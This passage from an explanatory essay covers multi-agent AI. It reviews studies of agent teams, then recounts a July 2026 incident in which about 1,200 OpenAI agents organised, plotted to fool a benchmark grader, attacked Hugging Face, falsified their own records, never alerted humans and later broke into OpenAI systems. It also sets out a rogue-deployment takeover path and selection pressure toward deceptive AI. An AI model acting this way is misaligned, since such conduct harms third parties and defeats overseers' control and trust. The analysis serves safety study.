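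Averaged over all the benchmarks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the effect varied by task. A financial analysis divides naturally into company filings, news and business operations, which agents can study at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent found the recipe for a wall, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

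Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was little left to gain. They used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes) for the same performance. By one measure, coordination errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. That measure reflects extra work rather than failed tasks, and the share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for single agents.

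The financial tasks closely resemble the example of agents A to D, so the hypothesis passed a fair test there. But the agents in each team all ran the same model with the same tools, so the comparison measures what agents gain by dividing up work. It provides little evidence about combining different skills and permissions, which is the main point of a patchwork.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, giving each side the same number of tokens for thinking. With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of the questions correctly and the best team design answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the difference was negligible (42.6% against 42.3%). Teams did better in some tests where the researchers had hidden or replaced 70% of the words in the source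 material, perhaps because working in steps helped them filter out the noise.

They also offer a mathematical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* a message that one team member writes after reading *C*. If *I* measures how much information one thing contains about another, then *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), meaning that the message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. An ideal agent with *C* could write *M* itself, so it can do at least as well as an agent that receives only *M*.

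This argument assumes that one agent can have all of *C*. In a network of firms, a hospital's records, a bank's accounts and a factory's fault reports belong to different owners, and perhaps no single agent is allowed to read them all. In that case, cooperating agents only have to outperform a single agent with partial knowledge, which is much easier than outperforming one that has all of *C*.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this situation. They gave two agents half of a puzzle each, with neither half sufficient to solve it, and compared the pair with a single agent that had both halves. Across 11 models and 32 tasks, pairs usually did worse than the single agent. Working in pairs cut the success rate of the weakest models by about half, and the loss shrank as models became more capable. Still, as a patchwork is supposed to do, pairs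 could solve puzzles that neither member had enough information to solve alone.

GPT-5 scored 0.93 without a weak partner and about 0.71 or 0.76 when paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano, depending on each model's position in the conversation. Most of the failures came from poor conversation. Agents invented facts, failed to ask for missing information, did not combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions that targeted these habits recovered about 38% of the loss, so part of the coordination problem is easy to fix.

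Coordination is harder in larger groups. If every agent may need to talk to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or six for a team of four and 1,225 for a team of fifty. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), which also divides information among agents, pairs lost 15–49% of a single agent's performance, and groups of fifty lost 80–100% on the harder tasks. In the web-development experiments of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Human organisations reduce the number of connections with managers and departments, and AI networks can presumably do the same, although important information can be lost at each extra layer.

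More capable models may still cooperate poorly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise their group's revenue in a game where agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Sun and colleagues found that coordination losses shrink with capability, but they gave both agents the same puzzle to finish, whereas Yadav and colleagues tested whether an agent would help others with their work.

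More open-ended cooperation remains difficult too. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best language model scored 17.5% for coordination on the hardest setting, about the same as agents that had practised for a billion steps. But most of these experiments used models weaker than the newest ones, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents coordinated well enough to attack Hugging Face. The results are good evidence that adding agents does not automatically make a system more capable, but they do little to show that large groups of AI agents will stay bad at working together.

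### Rivals and general models

Conflicting goals also make it difficult for a mixed network to plot against humans. An agent that works for one bank may profit from exposing fraud by another bank's agent. Different models are also less likely to share a blind spot than copies of one model. Evans and colleagues want to use these differences by giving AI systems opposing roles, much as a court has a judge and lawyers for each side. For example, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination. Collusion would weaken such checks, but a conspiracy that has to include most of a market's competing agents seems much less likely than one among copies of the same model.

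Rivalry gives far less protection against disempowerment that nobody intends, because competition drives it. A company that kept slow human managers for the public good could lose its customers to one that did not. Defenders could not solve this by finding a loyal AI to oppose a hostile one, since every AI involved might be loyal to its owner.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might still be easier to govern than a single mind, because authorities can record transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning. They propose giving every agent an identity linked to a legal owner, requiring deposits that agents forfeit if they misbehave, and limiting how much computing power any group can control. They also warn that safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones, and that agents may learn to stay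 just below any threshold that would trigger an investigation. They add that if a company or the network itself gained control of the bodies that enforce the rules, it could turn them against everyone else.

The patchwork hypothesis has a different problem if single models become general before networks do. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR, which measures this, has since estimated the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). These figures are for tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, so they do not show that any model can do everything people do. But they make it less likely that AGI will require a network of specialists.

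Networks would probably persist even if a general model is developed. However intelligent an agent is, it can't legally move money from an account it has no authority over or read a competitor's private files, so it will still need to deal with other agents. Those agents may be less diverse than they look. If 10,000 firms run agents built on models from three developers, a fault in one model could affect thousands of firms at once, and some of the agents meant to check one another would miss the same errors.

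## How 1,200 AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no dangerous collective agency among advanced AI systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and began dividing up work, forming a group that nobody had designed. About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

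The fullest account of how the group worked is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that about 95% of the agents were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The group was therefore much closer to a collective of copies than to a network of different systems, although each agent had its own task, its own memory and a budget that limited how long it could work.

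OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent, so agents with impossible tasks kept going and looked for ways to cheat.

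### From one request for help to 1,200 members

Late in the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help on a channel that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and three hours after that the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

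The group grew by recruiting existing agents, since its members could not start new ones. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, with further sets on 10 and 11 July. Most never found the channel, but those that did usually joined at once, often expressing great excitement.

Agents had formed groups like this before. According to OpenAI, its agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May. On 6 July the company replaced the service they had been using, which erased their messages. It began a new round of tests on the evening of 7 July, and some agents were in contact again by the following afternoon. Deleting the messages had ended one group but not the agents' tendency to form groups, which presumably came from training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI did not plan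 this group, but this training made one more likely.

As the channel filled up, the agents developed customs for using it. An agent could announce a HOLD to stop others from touching something, ask for a VETO on a risky plan, or declare itself the owner of a shared tool. On 9 July, one agent set up the first personal mailbox, but it received no messages. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted as another, 19 agents began signing important messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them.

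These customs sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change one shared file. When the file disappeared and B did not respond, agent D looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a high-stakes proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Others ignored holds or overwrote each other's work.

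### A successor with more time

PHASEONE10841 had a limited budget. About ten hours after its first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and much more time to work on it. It called itself PHASEONE plus a second part, which the published report replaces with "[big]". The new agent asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes and received a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor's reasoning shows that it skipped an inspection that the notes recorded as done.

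By then the group had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the program marking the test would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed on the first night. Instead, they spent days researching how to fool the check they expected.

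PHASEONE[big] organised much of this research. It reasoned that it should delegate instead of handling everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, falling from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July. Of 30 randomly sampled runs, 9 had received work that originated with it. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would mean that its work reached well over a hundred other agents.

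It influenced other agents through several layers. It put long-running agents in charge of a project to learn how the test was marked, and told them to recruit agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early the next day the recruiters found a promising volunteer, and at least half a dozen agents helped it prepare an experiment that revealed one small new fact about the marking program. The idea had come from a different agent two days earlier, and several of the agents that first tried it had already stopped running.

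### An attack that few agents were told to join

PHASEONE[big] was not the main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain clues about the marking, and asked whether anyone had login details. This remained a minor project for a day. On 10 July another agent found working credentials, and early on 11 July it discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers.

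Hundreds of agents then changed what they were doing within hours. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel at the time. New coordinators emerged and divided the attack into "lanes". The table shows the reasons that AI classifiers found in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
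|---|---|
| Information about the marking program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program used in their own test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

If these labels are roughly right, about three-quarters joined without being assigned to, and most did not mention helping others as a reason. They had similar problems, read the same news and saw the same opportunity. A group like this can change direction without a commander, so defenders can't count on stopping it by removing a leader.

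Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none did.

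That silence fits the idea that copies keep secrets better than people do. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently, with even a 0.25% chance of reporting the plot, there would have been only a 5% chance that none did. Either the chance was very low for every agent, or their decisions were strongly linked, as one would expect of copies with similar tasks. But some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that there was nobody to tell, so an agent might have reported the plot if there had been a clear way to do it.

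### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Several projects depended on experiments that could make an agent fail its own test. Some could crash the system of the agent that volunteered to run them. Others tested what happened after an agent submitted its work. Submitting ended the agent's run, so it could not see the result, but it could arrange for information to reach the agents still running. A group could therefore learn things that no single agent could, however long it ran.

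Recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. Some had almost used up their budgets. Others had seen the answer to their own task, reasoned that the marking program would fail them for it, and called themselves "poisoned". One poisoned agent agreed to an experiment, then asked to wait two more hours. Another agent replied that the first had no score to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, then decided to keep its promise.

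This behaviour doesn't require much altruism. As a hypothetical example, suppose an experiment is certain to make the volunteer fail but raises each of 200 other agents' chance of passing by one percentage point. On average, two more of them would pass. If the volunteer had only a 5% chance of passing, the experiment would be worthwhile to it if it valued another agent's pass at more than a fortieth of its own. If it had a 60% chance, that figure would rise to three-tenths.

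At least one agent made this kind of calculation and decided not to take the risk. It had invented the experiments that sent back information after submission, and others had already tried them. When its turn came, it judged that the risk to its task was more than 10% and the likely benefit small, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. Cotra discusses this case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* and says agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others, but not for a small one.

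The agents in July were much more helpful than those that Yadav and colleagues studied, which withheld information even when sharing it had no downside for them. Training may explain part of the difference, and so may the tests, because one agent passing did not make another less likely to pass. The incident therefore gives little evidence about whether copies would cooperate as readily if they had to compete for money, computing power or survival.

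### How much the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their first selection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they learned of the large shared projects only on the last visit, when OpenAI supplied a fuller set. They then found a likely author for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. They believe their final data contain a little over 90% of the activity on the main channel, but agents also communicated elsewhere. The investigation did not cover events after 13 July, and OpenAI removed some details before publication.

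Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found tampering in about 7% of the transcripts, all of it apparently small in scale.

Six days was too short for any team to read all this material, so the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise it. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and they could check only part of it by hand. They caught errors, including a chart that left out a large amount of data. They also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

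The broad outline is well supported because the messages exist and can be traced to their senders. The evidence is weaker for the agents' motives and for the claim that their organisation was effective. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the examiner they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AI systems are both better at coordinating than humans and much faster (Clark, 2026). The speed is clear, because few human organisations could redirect hundreds of workers in a morning. But the claim that they coordinate better seems too strong. Nobody compared the agents with 1,200 people given the same problem, and a human group might have asked sooner whether the examiner existed.

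### More than half way to a takeover?

Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cheating involved a single agent editing a test so that its own program passed, while a full takeover would involve agents taking over an AI company and then the world outside it. She was comparing the agents' numbers, cooperation and deceptiveness, and the length and ambition of their plans, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

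She fears that events could continue as follows:

1. Agents inside an AI company gain enough access to start other agents that no human knows about, with monitoring switched off. Cotra calls this a rogue deployment.
2. The hidden group recruits each new model, or tampers with its training data to make it loyal.
3. The company hands more and more AI research to its AI systems, so the group gradually gains control over how future models develop.
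4. Governments and armies come to depend on those models, and the group can then seize power by force.

Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the first step would probably be possible within six months unless security improved dramatically. She is much less certain how quickly AI will take over AI research, but thinks a well-hidden group could wait.

The July agents had not completed the first step of this sequence when the period under investigation ended, and they controlled no factories, weapons or people. "More than half way" is plausible for motives and cooperation, but the later steps may be much harder than the first and need abilities that nobody has seen such a group use.

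Another reason for doubt is that the agents had the narrow goal of passing a test. They might have stopped on the first night if told that their answers would be accepted. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. The incentives may also be fairly easy to change. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reported in October 2026 that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors had examined how the agents were marked. An agent that admitted failure received the same result as one caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes.

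But a narrow goal led the agents to seek things useful for almost any goal, such as internet access, login details and control of other computers. Cotra also doubts that we can rely on their indifference to humans. They planned around an automated examiner because they had read about one. She thinks that if they had read that people would check their work, they might have put the same effort into deceiving those people.

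The group's dependence on OpenAI is a stronger objection. Its members ran on the company's computers, within budgets the company had set, and could not increase their own numbers. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. The attack shrank, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The group scores badly on resistance to shutdown because its host could end most of its activity at once.

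What the group had learned lasted longer. On 13 July some of the remaining agents, with a new coordinator, turned back to OpenAI's own systems. According to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents based on a later model then found the old messages and built on them. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to a research cluster, where their activity was so conspicuous that OpenAI soon shut them down. They had been breaking into the systems of the same company that could switch them off. These later agents could use the earlier agents' work without ever having run alongside them, so stopping every agent is not enough if new ones can read what the old ones left behind.

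OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it had disabled some of them to measure the models' full abilities. Its claim is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about the sequence Cotra describes, which begins inside a company, where the newest models run first.

In November 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). His company was the victim of the attack, so he has no obvious reason to play it down, though he does have a commercial interest in open AI models. The article points out that his estimate is a personal judgement and that the rate of future catastrophes can't be calculated from this incident. Cotra's 50% is also a personal judgement, not a rate calculated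 from the incident.

In September OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called this the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models. No one knows how many similar groups have gone unnoticed. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, argues that outsiders learned of OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents attacked another company. Hugging Face, the victim, published an account of the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible.

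## Machines that replicate and evolve

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could recruit one another, but they could not start new agents. A population that made its own members could keep growing without a host, and if the copies differed from one another, it could also evolve. People call such machines "biological-like", but they use the term in two senses. In the first, the machine has no living parts but behaves like an organism in that it copies itself, the copies vary, and some variants spread more than others. In the second, part of the machine is alive, as when neurons grow on a chip.

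Replication and evolution pose different dangers. A factory that built perfect copies of itself could cover a continent without evolving. Evolution requires copies that differ and pass on their differences, and it could produce machines that nobody designed.

### Lem's metal insects

In his novel *The Invincible* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined machines that replicate and evolve. A spaceship's crew finds a planet dominated by clouds of tiny metal flies, descended from machines that alien visitors left there long before. The crew concludes that the machines fought one another for ages and that the small, simple ones outlasted the rest. A single fly is harmless, but a cloud can wipe a person's memory with electromagnetic interference, and the crew cannot destroy all the flies.

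Lem's *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (1983), also known as "The Upside-down Evolution", moves the idea to Earth. It is fiction too, in the form of a review of a history book from the year 2105. Swarms of artificial insects have replaced soldiers, tanks and aircraft. The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Instinct is cheaper than intelligence. A wasp can choose a cricket, paralyse it, dig a burrow and check that the burrow is dry, all with a minute nervous system. Most soldiers need no more than that.
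2. Small units survive what destroys large ones. The impact that killed the dinosaurs did much less harm to insects, so an army that faces nuclear weapons should become small and dispersed.
3. A swarm needs no command centre. Each artificial locust carries its own program, so an enemy gains little by cutting communications.

Lem also gave an economic reason for the change. Aircraft were becoming more expensive and computing cheaper, and he projected that a superpower could afford only 20 to 25 new planes in eighty years. This argument has held up best. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025. Production of the small drones that pilots fly by video in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year.

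Zebrowski (2021) argues in *Artificial Instinct* that Lem's robot stories are overlooked philosophy of AI. That seems fair, but a story can only show that an idea is coherent, and each premise still needs checking against real machines.

### What small machines can do

Lem thought instinct was obviously easier to produce than intelligence because it appeared almost a billion years earlier. Moravec's paradox suggests the opposite, that an insect's sight and movement may be hard to engineer because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining them. The wasp is also a weaker example of reliable instinct than it looks. While a wasp was inside her burrow, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved her cricket a short way from the entrance. She dragged it back and went in to check again, and he repeated the trick forty times with the same result. Other wasps caught on sooner, but in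 an artificial swarm of identical insects, an enemy that found such a trick could use it against every one.

Energy is a bigger problem. A battery's energy depends on its volume, while air resistance at a given speed depends on a machine's frontal area. If engineers shrink a drone to a tenth of its length, its battery holds a thousandth of the energy and it meets a hundredth of the resistance, so it can travel only a tenth as far. A drone with a range of 20 km would manage 2 km at a tenth of its length and 200 metres at a hundredth. The Black Hornet, a military scouting helicopter that weighs 33 grams, flies for about 25 minutes at up to 6 metres a second. It can travel about 9 km in still air but can't make headway against a moderate breeze.

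Small machines could drift on the wind or collect sunlight. In 2019 Harvard engineers flew a solar-powered robotic insect that weighed a quarter of a gram, but it needed lamps about three times as bright as sunlight and stayed up for less than a second.

The computer draws on the same energy. A 10-milligram battery holds about 9 joules, enough to run a one-watt chip for nine seconds or a one-milliwatt chip for two and a half hours. A milliwatt is enough to steer towards heat or light but far too little to run a language model. The insects could in theory think together by exchanging messages, but each message would use more of the 9 joules. In Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), a review of the novel in which Lem reused his swarms, the roboticist Robin Murphy remarks that Lem "hand waves" over power and communication.

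The second premise confuses the survival of a species with the survival of its members. Insects survived the extinction partly because they are numerous and breed quickly, but a single ant is easy to kill. If each attack destroyed 90% of a swarm, three attacks would reduce a billion machines to a million. If the survivors could double their number every day, they would make up the loss in ten days. If they could not reproduce, three more attacks would leave a thousand. Lem compared attacking a swarm to shooting at clouds, in which the holes fill up again. But no drone can yet build another drone, so a swarm could replace its losses only while reserves lasted.

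There is better evidence for the third premise, although many impressive swarms do have a command centre. In light shows with more than 10,000 drones, one computer works out every route in advance. In 2014 Harvard researchers had 1,024 coin-sized robots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star without central control, using messages between neighbours. This took about twelve hours on a flat table, and the researchers had sent every robot a picture of the shape beforehand. In Ukraine, soldiers have used software that lets a handful of drones divide up an attack among themselves, but people still choose the target.

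Decentralised swarms are hard to disable by destroying a leader. They may also be hard to redirect, because simple machines respond only in ways that somebody built in. The July agents changed plans together without a commander, but each was a capable language model. The flies in *The Invincible* react to threats without planning. They can defend their planet against visitors, but they would never set out to conquer Earth. Similar machines on Earth could make a region uninhabitable. To control humanity's future, they would need another system to choose targets and supply replacements, much as autonomous weapons would, and an enemy could attack that system instead.

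### From von Neumann to grey goo

How a machine could build its own replacement is an old question in mathematics. One difficulty is that a machine that works from a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan that includes the plan, and so on for ever. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this. His machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a written description of those three parts. It reproduces in three steps:

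1. The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine.

Von Neumann's machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the description never has to describe itself. Biologists discovered a few years later that living cells use DNA the same way. The machine could also evolve, since an accidental change to its description would pass to all its descendants.

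In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined replicators made of molecular machinery. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, and one replicator would become about 69 billion. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw materials long before. "Grey goo" became the name for replicators that escape and consume the living world.

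The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to bacteria too. A bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would also have descendants heavier than the Earth within two days. Real bacteria run short of food, poison themselves with their own waste and fall prey to other organisms. Artificial replicators would also need energy and the right materials, though they might have fewer natural enemies.

Drexler later concluded that manufacturers would have no use for such machines. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix described a factory whose tiny tools stay bolted in place, take instructions from outside and work only with specially prepared chemicals. The factory could make the parts for a second one, so production could still grow exponentially, but its tools could not gradually mutate. A replicator able to live in the wild would have to carry equipment for finding, breaking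 down and sorting natural materials, which would make it a worse tool.

Phoenix and Drexler therefore judged that runaway replicators would be difficult to build and that there was little incentive to try. They still wanted a ban, but worried more about nations using the technology for ordinary weapons. Their argument makes an accident unlikely, because a small mistake in a factory would not produce grey goo. The argument is weaker against an AI or an army that wants machines able to survive without supplies. Even then, releasing grey goo would be a poor first move for an AI that runs in a data centre, since the replicators could consume the data centre too. Nobody has built either the replicator or the factory.

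### Factories that build factories

Larger machines could also multiply exponentially. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes this growth in stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and even with present technology the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. Very small machines might eventually replicate in days or weeks.

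Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage using American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own. Binder replaces the human workers in the model with robots and chips, then uses von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if the economy put all its output into expansion.

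Suppose an industrial complex that contains everything from mines to robot workshops can build a second complex in a year, after replacing its own worn-out parts. If every complex does the same, there are 2 after one year, 4 after two and 32 after five. If half the output goes to houses, food and other things for people, the number of complexes grows by 50% a year and reaches 7.6 after five years. This is close to Binder's estimate that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The table shows what his estimates would mean over five years.

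| Binder's assumption | Time to double | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|
| The automated economy reinvests everything | About 1 year | 32 times |
| It reinvests half | 20 months | 8 times |
| It burns no fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years | About 6 times |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | 4 years, then 2 more | 2.8 times |

Present economies can't grow like this because new factories would have no one to work in them. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. His fast estimates apply to an economy that robots already run. The last row is a better guide to the early years, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machines needed to build them.

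Denain and Rivière looked more closely at these early years, when human engineers and managers would still be in charge. They identified factories and certain parts as the main bottlenecks. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for the force a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so even using all of them would allow only 500,000 humanoids a year.

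By one estimate, if demand suddenly soared at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate mostly leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production later.

Binder considers several other obstacles. Minerals would probably last for many doublings, but cheap oil would not. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This estimate is too optimistic for skills that take years to learn, such as repairing the machines that make advanced chips. Governments could also forbid such growth, though a country that did so might fall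 behind one that did not. Binder notes that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

A whole network of mines, power stations, chip plants and workshops could double in size without any single factory being able to copy itself. If one essential industry stopped, growth would soon stop elsewhere. In a 1980 NASA study, a self-copying factory on the Moon would still have received electronics from Earth. The smallest machine system that can reproduce without help from living things may be about as large as an industrial economy.

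Compared with grey goo, such an economy would be slow, enormous and easy to see. It would also begin with the permission of governments and investors, who could cut off its materials or electricity while it was small. But an AI that controlled it could do without human workers, which other forms of AI have no clear way to do. It is also more plausible than grey goo because people would have a strong motive to build it, a motive that Phoenix and Drexler argued was missing for grey goo.

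### Why evolution might favour selfish AI

Factories that copy a fixed design do what the designer intended, or at least go wrong in the same way every time. Dan Hendrycks, one of the proposers of mutual assured AI malfunction, worries about designs that change. He argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI even though people build it. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks expects AI to meet all of them:

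1. Variation: AI agents differ in their goals, abilities and limits, because companies adapt them to different jobs.
2. Inheritance, which he calls retention: new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old models, reuse their training data or imitate successful rivals. Exact copying isn't necessary.
3. Differential success: some agents spread further than others, because customers prefer them or because they are hard to remove.

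The Price equation, a general description of evolution that does not refer to genes or life, shows why these conditions are enough. If offspring have the same trait value as their parents on average, the trait's average value changes over one generation by Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, where *z* is an agent's trait value, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more copies.

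In a hypothetical population of AI agents, half never break the law and half break it when they are unlikely to be caught. The lawbreakers are more profitable, so companies make an average of 1.1 copies of each lawbreaker and one copy of each law-abiding agent. The covariance between lawbreaking and the number of copies is 0.025, and the average number of copies is 1.05, so the lawbreakers' share rises by 2.4 percentage points in one generation, to 52.4%. After ten generations it is 72%, and after fifty it is 99%. A generation of AI might last a few months, or much less if AI systems design their successors.

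Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. An agent that has become embedded in a company's daily work is more likely to remain in use and serve as a model for later agents than one that is easy to switch off. He therefore expects selection to favour self-preservation, power-seeking and deception.

The conclusion depends on why people copy some agents and not others. In the invented example, lawbreaking spreads because it makes money and the owners don't mind or don't notice. If inspectors found and removed one lawbreaker in eleven each generation, the advantage would disappear, and if they found more, honesty would spread. Selection will happen wherever Lewontin's three conditions hold, but it need not favour selfishness. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and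 they mostly became more useful because users abandoned the bad ones.

### Breeding or evolution in the wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich develop this objection by comparing AI development with the domestication of animals. Wolves had to survive on their own, but people chose which dogs had puppies and often preferred friendly, obedient ones. AI developers have even more control, because they can change a model's design directly. Even fierce competition between companies may favour docile products if customers want them.

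Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, also denies that a chatbot's false statements are deception in the biological sense. A moth with misleading markings leaves more offspring if they fool birds, but he thinks a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is doubtful, because, as Hendrycks points out, a product can spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't. Training can also reward a model for an answer that fools the person or program that marks it. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that a trait that pleases people, such as flattery, can help a model survive even if its developer wants to get rid of it.

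The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take a position closer to Hendrycks's in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases one is a breeder. An ecosystem might develop if software copied itself across neglected devices and nobody decided which versions survived.

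They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, AI could inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful changes to arise by chance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on variants that already exist. In Lamarckian evolution, later agents inherit what earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, agents also control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. The last two could be very fast, but they also look more like engineering, and people may still control the agents that carry it out.

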